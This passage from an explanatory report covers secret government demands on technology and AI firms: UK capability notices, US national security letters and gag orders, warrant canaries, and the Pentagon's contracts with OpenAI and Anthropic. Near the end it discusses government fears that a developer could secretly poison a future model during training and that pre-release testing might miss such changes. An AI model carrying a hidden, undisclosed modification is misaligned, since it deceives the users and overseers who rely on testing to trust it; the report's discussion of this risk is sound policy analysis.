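| Technical assistance request | Head of a police, security or intelligence agency | Nothing, because it is voluntary |
| Technical assistance notice | Head of the security service or a police agency | Help in ways it already can |
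| Technical capability notice | Attorney-General, with the communications minister's approval | Build a new ability to help |

Disclosing any of the three without permission can bring up to five years in prison. The law forbids agencies from using them to make a company build a "systemic weakness" (one that affects a whole class of technology) or leave one unfixed. Critics have questioned since 2018 how much this ban protects people, because the definition allows weaknesses aimed at a particular person's device. Britain's Act has no equivalent ban.

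The voluntary level is the most interesting to compare with informal arrangements. Police can ask a company for help, but the government must publish how many such requests police make each year. The published figures exclude requests from intelligence agencies. In the first two reporting years, Australian police used only voluntary requests.

### Could an AI chatbot provider receive a British notice?

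No AI developer has publicly said that it has received a technical capability notice, and a developer that had received one would need the Home Secretary's permission to say so. The government could issue a notice to an AI developer only if the developer counts as a telecommunications operator.

Section 261 of the Act defines that term broadly. An operator is, among other things, anyone who offers people in Britain a service for using a system that transmits communications. Such services include those that help users create, manage or store communications. The definition of a communication includes signals between a person and a thing, so it need not involve two people.

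Suppose someone in Leeds asks a chatbot to draft an email. The request travels over the internet from a person to a machine, and the service stores the conversation. It also creates a message that the user may send to someone else. Each of these facts fits the definition. A developer could reply that it is at the receiving end of the conversation, like a shop that takes orders on its website, and doesn't carry messages for other people. This reply has some force, but the government's codes of practice say that websites and apps can be operators too, to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service. The broad reading therefore looks stronger, although no court has publicly applied it to a chatbot. (Australia's law would be easier to apply, since it covers any electronic service with users in the country.)

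A notice can only require help with the warrants and data requests that the Act provides for. It could plausibly require a developer to keep conversations in a form the company can read, or to remove encryption the company has added. It probably could not make a chatbot favour the government's opinions or refuse fewer military questions, since no warrant under the Act calls for either.

AI agents raise a harder question because an agent may already have access to a suspect's files and email. The Act also allows warrants for "equipment interference", or hacking, and officials could argue that a notice should oblige the developer to help use that access. But the government could not enforce such a notice in court against a developer based abroad, because the Act's provision for overseas enforcement excludes hacking warrants.

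Most chatbot companies can already read what users type, so for now a notice might do little more than stop them from giving up that ability. But some AI services are starting to prevent such access. Apple, for example, designed the servers that handle its AI features so that its staff cannot see users' requests. A notice covering those servers would raise the same dispute as the one over ADP.

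## National security letters, transparency reports and warrant canaries

British ministers can order a company to build a means of access. The national security letter, the FBI's best-known secret demand, is weaker because it covers only records that a company already holds. The letters matter here mainly because years of argument over their gag orders largely settled what American companies may publish about secret demands. AI developers now write their transparency reports under the same rules.

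### What a letter can demand

The main statute, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records* in the U.S. Code, applies to telephone companies and to providers of electronic communication services, such as email. The FBI director can sign a letter or delegate signing to headquarters officials ranked deputy assistant director or higher, or to special agents in charge of field offices. The signer certifies that the records are relevant to an authorised investigation into international terrorism or foreign spying. No judge sees the letter before the FBI sends it. National security letters have a statutory basis, unlike the exigent letters that FBI agents once gave to telephone companies.

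One subsection of the statute requires companies to hand over "electronic communication transactional records", but the next, on what the FBI may request, lists only a customer's name, address, length of service and telephone billing records. The FBI has preferred the broader phrase, although Justice Department lawyers advised in 2008 that the shorter list was exhaustive. James Comey, a later FBI director, called the gap a typo, and in 2016 the Senate narrowly rejected an amendment that would have closed it. A company can therefore refuse to provide more than the shorter list, though small companies without good legal advice may not know this.

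Neither reading covers the content of messages, so the FBI would need a warrant or court order to read someone's chatbot conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the letters as a way to request "limited information about a user's identity". Other statutes let the FBI use letters for bank records and credit reports. The Congressional Research Service report *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* lists five such provisions in all.

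The duty to comply with a national security letter covers only records in the company's "custody or possession", so the FBI can't use one to make a developer add a capability, start keeping logs, loosen a classifier or retrain a model. Each letter must also name a particular person, entity, telephone number or account. That requirement rules out bulk collection, and it would also seem to rule out using a letter to find out who typed a certain prompt.

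Federal law, in the part of the U.S. Code titled *War and National Defense*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish a count of national security letters every April. ODNI's latest *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) lists 8,865 letters for 2025, containing 29,203 requests for information. That is about 18% fewer letters than in 2024, when ODNI counted 10,854 letters and 37,267 requests. Neither figure shows how many people the letters concerned, because a letter that lists three email addresses counts as one letter and three requests, and the FBI often sends several letters about the same person. ODNI also doesn't break the count down by company or industry, so it doesn't show how many letters went to AI developers.

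### How the gag order works

A national security letter usually comes with a gag, which applies only if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's life or safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company and its staff may then tell no one that the FBI has asked for the records, except the people they need in order to comply, a lawyer, and anyone else the FBI approves. All of these people come under the same gag. The FBI can ask for the names of the people a company tells, but not for the name of its lawyer.

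A company can challenge the letter, the gag or both. Under section 3511 of title 18, as the legal website FindLaw reproduces it, a federal court can cancel or change a letter if compliance would be "unreasonable, oppressive, or otherwise unlawful". To challenge the gag, the company doesn't even have to sue:

1. The company notifies the government that it wants a court to review the gag.
2. The government has 30 days to ask a court for a nondisclosure order. The gag stays in force in the meantime.
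3. The government gives the court a statement of specific facts showing why disclosure may cause one of the listed harms. The judge may read classified parts of it without the company present.
4. The judge must keep the gag if there is "reason to believe" that disclosure may cause such a harm.

This makes the government responsible for going to court, which improves on the original law. The standard is still easy to meet, because the government has to show only that harm may result. A company that wants to get on with its business also has little reason to send the notice, because winning would only give it permission to talk.

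Congress added a second check in 2015 by requiring the Attorney General to set up periodic reviews of existing gags. The FBI now reconsiders a gag when the investigation closes, and also three years after a full investigation opens. Some companies have published old letters as a result, including Yahoo, which released three in 2016.

### Nicholas Merrill's eleven years

The procedure owes much to Nicholas Merrill, who in 2004 ran Calyx, a small internet access and consulting business in New York. That year an FBI agent came to the office with a letter about one of its subscribers. In Frontline's *Gag Order Gone, Secrets of a National Security Letter are Revealed* (2015), Merrill says that no court or judge had signed or stamped it. He took the letter to the American Civil Liberties Union, where Jaffer was one of his lawyers. Jaffer (2015) recalls that Merrill knew a little about the subscriber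 but wasn't sure why the FBI wanted the information.

Merrill sued, and for six years he had to use the name "John Doe". The FBI withdrew its demand for the data in 2006 but kept defending the gag, according to the ABA Journal. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled in his case that the government had to seek court review whenever a recipient objected to a gag, and Congress later wrote that rule into the statute. In 2010 he won the right to identify himself as the recipient, but he still could not say what the letter had asked for.

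He sued again in 2014 with the help of a clinic at Yale Law School. Judge Victor Marrero ruled for him in a *Decision and Order* (2015) dated 28 August, which became public in September. The Intercept (2015) reported that this was the first time a court had fully lifted such a gag since 2001, when Congress expanded the FBI's power to issue the letters. The government had blacked out details as trivial as the last letter of "telephone numbers", and Marrero noted that even a dim suspect could identify it by going through the alphabet.

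Merrill published the letter's attachment at the end of November. The FBI had asked for the subscriber's addresses, telephone numbers, screen names and merchandise orders, and anything else that Calyx considered a transactional record. According to Techdirt's *Recipient Of FBI National Security Letter Can Finally Reveal Details, 11 Years* (2015), Merrill could now disclose that the FBI believed it could use a letter to get a person's complete web browsing history, the internet addresses of everyone they had corresponded with, and the location of their phone.

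For eleven years, the gag mostly served to keep the public from learning how broadly the FBI interpreted its own powers, rather than to protect an investigation. The FBI had stopped asking for this subscriber's data after two years. Only one person could have told Congress from experience how the letters worked, and the gag prohibited that while Congress was debating whether to renew the law behind them.

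### Reporting bands

Until 2014 the government treated even the number of secret demands a company had received as classified. It relaxed this rule after Edward Snowden's disclosures, and Congress turned the new policy into law in 2015. The law gives a company under a gag four ways to report national security letters and demands under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

| Option | What the company counts | Width of band | Frequency and delay | Used by |
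|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letters, FISA demands for content and FISA demands for other data, each separately | 1,000 | Twice a year; FISA figures at least 180 days late | |
| 2 | The same | 500 | The same | AT&T |
| 3 | Everything together | 250 | Twice a year, for the previous 180 days | OpenAI, Snap |
| 4 | Everything together | 100 | Once a year, at least a year late | Anthropic |

Under each option, the company also gives a band for the number of accounts or other identifiers that the demands targeted. The first two options have an extra delay for new products. If a company has never received a FISA demand about a particular service, the first such demand stays out of its figures for 540 days. A new version of an existing product doesn't qualify for this delay, but a company's first chatbot presumably would.

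The lowest band always starts at zero, so "0-99" could mean no demands or 99. A higher band shows that the company received at least some. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported 250-499 demands in one six-month period, affecting 1,500-1,749 account identifiers. AT&T's *Transparency Report* gives 0-499 FISA demands for content in the first half of 2025, and at least 15,000 targeted identifiers. Together, these two figures imply an average of at least 30 identifiers per demand, and probably many more.

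### Twitter's attempt to publish exact numbers

In April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a draft transparency report covering the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish the exact number of secret demands it had received or, failing that, much narrower bands, such as 1-24. It also wanted to write "zero" for any kind of demand it had not received. The FBI replied that these details were classified. It suggested Twitter could tell users that only an "infinitesimally small percentage" of them were affected, without giving the numbers needed to check this.

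Twitter sued that October and lost in March 2023, when the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* that the bands did not violate the First Amendment. The court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a restriction on speech to pass. The government had to show that it was pursuing a compelling interest and that it had restricted no more speech than necessary. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the case depended on the second requirement.

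The government argued that exact numbers would show foreign adversaries which services it was watching and which were safe to use. This is convincing for a small company. If a messaging service with 2,000 users reported zero demands for three years and then reported one, a spy among those users would have good reason to leave. It is less clear why a spy would leave Twitter, which had hundreds of millions of users, or why figures from 2013 would still be dangerous in 2023. The judges wrote that they had been persuaded by classified evidence, which they were not free to describe. Judge VanDyke thought the unclassified evidence was enough by itself, because courts must defer so heavily to the government's view of such dangers.

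Twitter's lawyers never saw the classified evidence. The lower court had told the government to put two of them through security clearance, and one passed the background check. The government then refused to show him the material, saying he did not "need to know" it, and the appeals court agreed that Twitter had no right to it. EFF, which had supported Twitter in court, called the ruling "disappointing" and "dangerous". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

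### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

The two AI developers sort ordinary requests in almost the same way. Content requests are for what a user typed or received, and usually come with a search warrant. Non-content requests are for details such as a name, email address or payment information.

| Company and period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | National security band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
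| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 | None given |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 | 0-249 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | None on its summary page |
| Anthropic, July–December 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0-99 (for 2023) |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0-99 (for 2024) |

Requests to OpenAI for content and for non-content data each grew about elevenfold in eighteen months. Some of that increase must come from OpenAI gaining users, and some from police learning that chatbot logs exist. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI provided data in response to 62 of 75 content requests, 146 of 224 non-content requests and one of ten emergency requests.

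Anthropic reports far fewer requests. It received one in the second half of 2024, for which it provided no data, and none in the first half of 2025. In the second half of 2025, it received 22 requests and provided data for nine. The report for that period was the latest on Anthropic's transparency page as of the page's July 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026).

A reported band of "0-99" doesn't show whether a company has received any national security demands. A company that has never received one is under no gag and can truthfully write "none", but it can also choose to print "0-99" from the beginning. That may be the wiser policy for the company, because its report then doesn't have to change when the first letter arrives. OpenAI gave no national security figure for late 2024 and gave one for late 2025. Its first secret demand might have arrived in between, or it might equally have just revised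 its report template.

Anthropic's reports, like OpenAI's, have no category for capability requests. OpenAI's omission stems from its user data policy, which took effect in January 2026 and covers requests to disclose or preserve data and to remove or restrict content (OpenAI, 2026). The policy has no procedure for requests to change a product. An official who wanted such a change would presumably ask an executive or the government sales team, and the request may never reach the people who compile the report.

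Preservation requests, in which the police ask a company to save an account's data while they get a warrant, are a little closer to requests to build a capability. They change what the company stores, but only for named accounts and for a limited time. OpenAI keeps the data for up to 90 days and can extend that by another 90. Anthropic received seven preservation requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts.

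Other companies already use finer categories. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2025 has separate entries for wiretap orders and for orders to record the origins and destinations of future communications. Both kinds of order require a company to deliver data as it comes in, and the company may have to set something up to do so. A line for requests to alter a product would be a small addition to such a report, at least for requests the company is allowed to disclose.

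### Looking for a user by prompt

A warrant for everyone who had ever typed a certain phrase would count in these reports as one content request, the same as the 2025 ChatGPT warrant, which started from prompts that a suspect had described.

The second warrant would affect far more users, because the company would have to search everyone's stored conversations and hand over any matches. A short question about a poison might match thousands of students, novelists and worried parents, though a long and unusual prompt might match only one person. Police have used this method on search engines for years. In 2023 Colorado's Supreme Court let prosecutors use evidence from a warrant that had required Google to identify people who searched for an address before a fatal arson there. The court relied partly on the police having acted in good faith, so it didn't approve such warrants in general.

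OpenAI's policy offers some protection because it requires a request to include enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A company could reasonably cite that requirement to reject a search for a common phrase. It could also decide that a distinctive prompt is enough to identify an account, which is roughly what happened in 2025. The policy doesn't mention prompts, and a court could order the search anyway.

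OpenAI's published figures put an upper limit on how widely it has disclosed conversations. In the second half of 2025, 62 content requests led it to hand over data from 84 accounts. Unless the count is wrong, no search by prompt in those six months led OpenAI to give police the conversations of hundreds of people. The figures don't show how many conversations OpenAI searched to find the 84 accounts.

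### How a warrant canary works

Some companies regularly state that they haven't received a secret demand, because a gag order would stop them from disclosing one. In a typical warrant canary, the company posts a dated statement such as "we have never received a national security letter" and promises to renew it every month or quarter. If a letter arrives, the company lets the statement lapse, and readers who were watching notice that it has gone. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried to warn them of gas.

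After 2001, librarians tried an early version of the warrant canary, posting signs that said the FBI had not been there and advised visitors to watch for the signs' removal. Carefully made online canaries carry a cryptographic signature to prove who wrote them and quote recent headlines to prove they were not written months in advance.

The legal theory behind warrant canaries is that the government can sometimes force people to keep quiet but can't force them to lie. It draws on Supreme Court rulings against compelled speech. In 1943 the court held that schools could not make children salute the flag, and in 1977 it held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the state motto on his number plate. Governments can make businesses publish facts, such as the ingredients of food, but an order to keep publishing a false statement would be much harder to defend.

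A good counterargument is that the gag forbids a company from telling anyone the FBI has asked for records, and removing a canary tells them through a signal the company designed for that purpose. A judge might well decide that the company broke the gag by removing the statement, or that it created the problem itself by posting one. No American court has publicly ruled on whether the government can make a company keep a false canary posted.

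The Twitter case comes closest. The court upheld a rule that bars a company under a gag order from reporting "zero" in any category, even when that is true. So a company that has received one national security letter apparently can't publish a canary saying it has received no FISA orders. This means canaries are mainly an option for companies that have never received a secret demand. Large companies are unlikely to stay in that position for long, because the FBI sends thousands of letters a year.

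Other countries can be stricter. In 2015, Australia made it a crime to reveal whether or not a warrant for a journalist's telephone and internet records exists, which bans canaries about those warrants. A British company that removed a canary after receiving a technical capability notice would not have First Amendment protection.

### Apple, Reddit and Canary Watch

At the end of its first transparency report, in November 2013, Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind the bulk collection of telephone records. In September 2014 journalists noticed that the statement was missing from the next two reports. Apple did not explain the omission, and many people concluded that it had received such an order. But the government had introduced its reporting bands in January 2014, between the first report and the later ones, so Apple's lawyers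 may instead have decided that the statement no longer fitted the rules.

Reddit's case looks stronger. In its report for 2014, Reddit stated that it had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. It left that statement out of its next report, in March 2016. When users asked about the omission, the chief executive, Steve Huffman, replied that he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". If Reddit had dropped the statement by accident, it would probably have put it back. Even so, the public doesn't know whether Reddit received a classified request or, if it did, what kind it was or whom it concerned.

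Riseup, a Seattle collective that provides email to political activists, failed to renew its canary in late 2016. In February 2017 it disclosed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, one concerning a group that extorted money by threatening to knock websites offline and the other concerning a ransomware account. The lapsed canary had correctly indicated secret orders, but it had also alarmed thousands of activists about two criminal investigations unrelated to them. Riseup narrowed the canary's wording afterwards.

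In 2015 EFF and several other groups set up a website, Canary Watch, to track these statements. One of the partners was the Calyx Institute, a nonprofit that Merrill had founded. The site followed about 70 canaries and closed after little more than a year. Its organisers had found that companies used different wording, published in different places and often missed their own deadlines. Software could detect that a page had changed, but a person had to work out whether the change meant anything, and often could not.

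### How much to infer from a missing canary

An example with invented numbers illustrates the organisers' difficulty. Suppose 10% of companies with a canary have received a secret order. Of these, 60% take the canary down, while the rest leave it up because they think removing it is too great a legal risk, or because they forget. Among the companies with no order, 5% let the canary lapse through carelessness or a change of lawyers.

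| Out of 1,000 companies | Canary gone | Canary still up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an order | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Received no order | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

Of the 105 companies whose canary has gone, 60 received an order, so a canary's disappearance raises the estimated probability of an order from 10% to about 57%. That is a large increase, but it still leaves about a 43% chance that the company received no order. Of the 895 companies whose canary is still up, 40 received an order, or about 4.5%, so a surviving canary is mildly reassuring.

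Calculating with odds gives the same result. A company with an order is 12 times as likely to remove its canary as a company without one (60% divided by 5%). Multiplying the starting odds of an order, 1 to 9, by 12 gives 12 to 9, which is a probability of 57%.

The result depends heavily on how often companies without an order let a canary lapse. If only 1% did, the 57% would rise to 87%, and if 20% did, it would fall to 25%. The result also depends on the courts. If judges started requiring companies to leave their canaries up, so that only 10% of those with an order took them down, a missing canary would imply about an 18% chance of an order. A surviving canary would imply about a 9.5% chance, close to the estimate before checking the canary.

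A missing canary is less likely to mean that a company received a secret order when such orders are rare. If only 1% of companies had received one, and the other numbers in the table stayed the same, a missing canary would imply about an 11% chance that the company had received an order. Secret orders to change a product are probably much rarer than secret orders for data, so most alarms from a canary about product changes would be false.

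### A canary about changes to an AI product

No major AI developer appears to publish a warrant canary, and the reports from OpenAI and Anthropic contain none. The nearest examples come from companies that store or carry other people's data. Snowflake's *Law Enforcement Requests Transparency Report* (2026) states that the company "has not built backdoors for any government (U.S. or foreign)" into its platform. Cloudflare has given more detail. In 2019, its public list of things it had never done included installing law enforcement equipment on its network, handing over its encryption keys and weakening its encryption at a government's request.

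These statements describe what a company has built, so a company that has refused many requests can still make them truthfully. They also depend on what the company means by a backdoor. The printer makers could truthfully have made the same statement as Snowflake, since tracking dots don't give anyone access to a printer.

A useful statement from an AI developer would have to be much more specific. It might read: "From 1 July to 31 December, no government asked us, in writing or in conversation, to change the weights, system prompts, classifiers, routing, output marks or logging of our public products in any way that we have not disclosed." This wording includes conversations because informal arrangements often leave little on paper, and "asked" covers requests that the company turned down. It lists the parts because a developer could otherwise deny changing "the model" after changing only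 the classifier in front of it. Someone would also have to sign the statement after asking the teams that train the models, run the servers and sell to governments.

A developer might be unable to publish a broad canary for innocent reasons. Governments test models before release, report dangerous answers about weapons, and ask for fixes that the company would rather not describe, because the description would help people misuse the model. These contacts are so frequent that a broad canary would become false within a month. The company's lawyers would then add exceptions for safety testing, security fixes and government customers, until one of the exceptions could cover the kind of request people worry about.

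The person who signs a transparency report might also not know about a secret request, just as most of Crypto AG's staff did not know who owned the firm. An agency that wanted a secret change to a model could deal with two or three engineers with security clearances, who would be breaking the law if they told the colleague who writes the report.

Finally, a canary works only if the company wants to warn its users. Merrill and Riseup did, but the telegraph companies that copied messages for thirty years and the printer makers did not. A company that agrees with the government's request, or wants the government's next contract, can leave the statement up. In the United States this carries some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, but the commission would first have to learn of the deception.

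## The Pentagon's requests for changed AI models

A company that wants a government contract has little reason to tell the public what the government asked for during the negotiations. The best-documented request to change an AI model arose in such a negotiation, between OpenAI and the US Department of Defense, and the public learned of it only because journalists sued for the paperwork. Around the same time, Anthropic refused a different demand from the department, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal work. (Since September 2025 the administration has also called the department the Department of War, the name that the court papers use.)

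### The 2025 prototype contracts

By July 2025 the Pentagon had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototype AI tools, each worth up to $200 million. The public knew very little about what the companies would deliver. A Pentagon spokesman talked about equipping "warfighters with 21st-century technology", and Google promised "agile, proven technology". The public could not tell from these statements whether the military was buying the same chatbots as everyone else or ordering different ones.

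More details came out in September 2026 through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily blacked out. The companies had agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics to combat.

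All four contracts had a clause on sharing information between the department and the companies. The department could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the department on how their models performed and comment on its AI strategy. Google was also supposed to explain how America's adversaries were using AI.

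Another clause required the companies to forecast the risks of their own upcoming models, so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise". This is sensible up to a point, since developers see new models first. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have had little supporting evidence. The department probably needs the developers' information, but it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

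The contracts described future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for practical military problems, from analysing intelligence to running autonomous systems. Both sides therefore expected the models to change in response to what the military needed, which in a prototype contract is not in itself a sign of wrongdoing. Later amendments added more items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public can see that the Pentagon ordered more items, but not whether any of them was a changed model.

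### The clause on refusals

The government left one such item readable. An updated OpenAI contract, numbered P00003, listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The clause set no target rate and did not specify which prompts would count, so it could describe anything from a model that will translate a terrorist manual for an intelligence analyst to one that never declines to help choose targets for an airstrike. The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused the latter request. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards, which the wording allows but doesn't require.

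OpenAI says it never agreed to the clause. The evidence on whether it did is confusing:

- The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts and told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the papers it received carries a draft marking.
- A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003 that day.
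- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard this because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.
- Days after that, the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, with no definite date.

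OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said the department had proposed the language in a draft, OpenAI had rejected it, and the department had agreed to take it out. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, also suggested that the document might be a draft, but he wasn't sure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised The Intercept a full account and then stopped replying.

OpenAI's denial establishes that the Pentagon made the request, but whether OpenAI ever accepted it is still disputed. OpenAI's account seems somewhat more likely, because lying would be reckless when a judge could order the government to release the signed contract. The February signature doesn't refute that account, since a draft and a final version can have the same number. But it is hard to see how a government lawyer came to confirm the wrong document during a lawsuit about it.

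The two denials also differ slightly. OpenAI says it "never agreed" to such language, while a Pentagon spokesman said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract, which would still be true if a superseded contract had contained it. The version OpenAI signed on 27 February can't settle the matter because the government blacked out its section on mission models.

### What Anthropic refused

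Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was mainly about contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of Claude in weapons that kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next.

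In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic did not agree by then, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which implied that Claude was dangerous to national security. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which implied that Claude was essential and which he said could compel Anthropic to provide it without the restrictions.

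Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed in early March. The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, signed the memo calling the company an unacceptable threat on 2 March, but on the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that "we are very close here".

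The demand for "all lawful uses" was strictly a request for permission rather than for a new capability. Anthropic's two limits were written terms. It could not enforce them by technical means or see what the department typed into Claude, so dropping them would have changed what the department was allowed to do without changing the model. In practice, permission and capability are hard to separate, because a customer allowed to use Claude for autonomous weapons would soon ask for a version that was good at the work and didn't refuse it.

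### Two designations and two court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. It won one case and lost the other.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
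| Risk the law covers | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Effect | The court set the designation aside | The designation remains in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. In August she found that the actions were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The four-page memo behind the designation said the company's risk level had risen partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government had also skipped steps the law required, and Anthropic saw the supporting documents only after it sued. The company had told the court that the measures could cut its 2026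 revenue by billions of dollars.

The appeals court in Washington applied the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open insistence on limits. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

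Henderson's warning seems right about the incentives. A developer could once assume that, at worst, rejecting a contract term meant losing the contract. After this ruling, it could also lose its subcontracts with other military suppliers. The next company that receives a clause about refusals will consider that risk, whether or not anyone at the Pentagon mentions it.

Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the September decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November,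 according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic in the meantime. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. Two months later, the government issued a separate export order on Anthropic's models.

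### The Pentagon's fear of a hidden change

The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model doesn't change. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. By late March, the government's lawyers were arguing instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version during training without telling the Pentagon.

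Lin found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would do this, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court found the testing less reassuring because, it said, the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves.

Training can alter a model in ways that are hard to see afterwards, as the appeals court says, but this is equally true of OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models, so it is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic. It is also an awkward argument for a government to make, because if the Pentagon might miss a developer's secret change despite testing each version before using it, ordinary users would be much less likely to notice a change made at the Pentagon's request.

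### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case starts from democratic control. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a technology company, and Congress and the courts already decide what the military may do. The Pentagon also worries that a commander with minutes to act can't wait for a vendor to respond. Michael said in a court declaration that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to media reports that Bot Mutiny found in the appeals court's opinion, the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

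*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's case was partly about engineering. It had trained and tested Claude, and it didn't think the model was reliable enough to control weapons without a person involved. A manufacturer that knows its engine fails above a certain altitude should say so, and can reasonably refuse to sell it for higher flights. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. For instance, the government can lawfully obtain scattered facts about people, and an AI system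 could combine them into detailed profiles of everyone in a city. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, and Lin's ruling leaves it free to do so. The word "lawful" is a harder problem. The NSA's surveillance programme after September 2001 rested on one Justice Department lawyer's flawed and secret opinion that it was lawful. A contract for "all lawful uses" would probably have allowed the NSA to run that programme with AI. When the executive branch interprets the law in secret, the company and the public can barely check whether it is obeying a limit that refers only to the law.

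Anthropic's limits had a serious weakness too, because the company couldn't see how the military was using Claude. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. A lawyer inside the department can still cite a contractual ban, but the department decides whether to obey it. Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, is worried that private companies have any say in decisions about war that belong to states.

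### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

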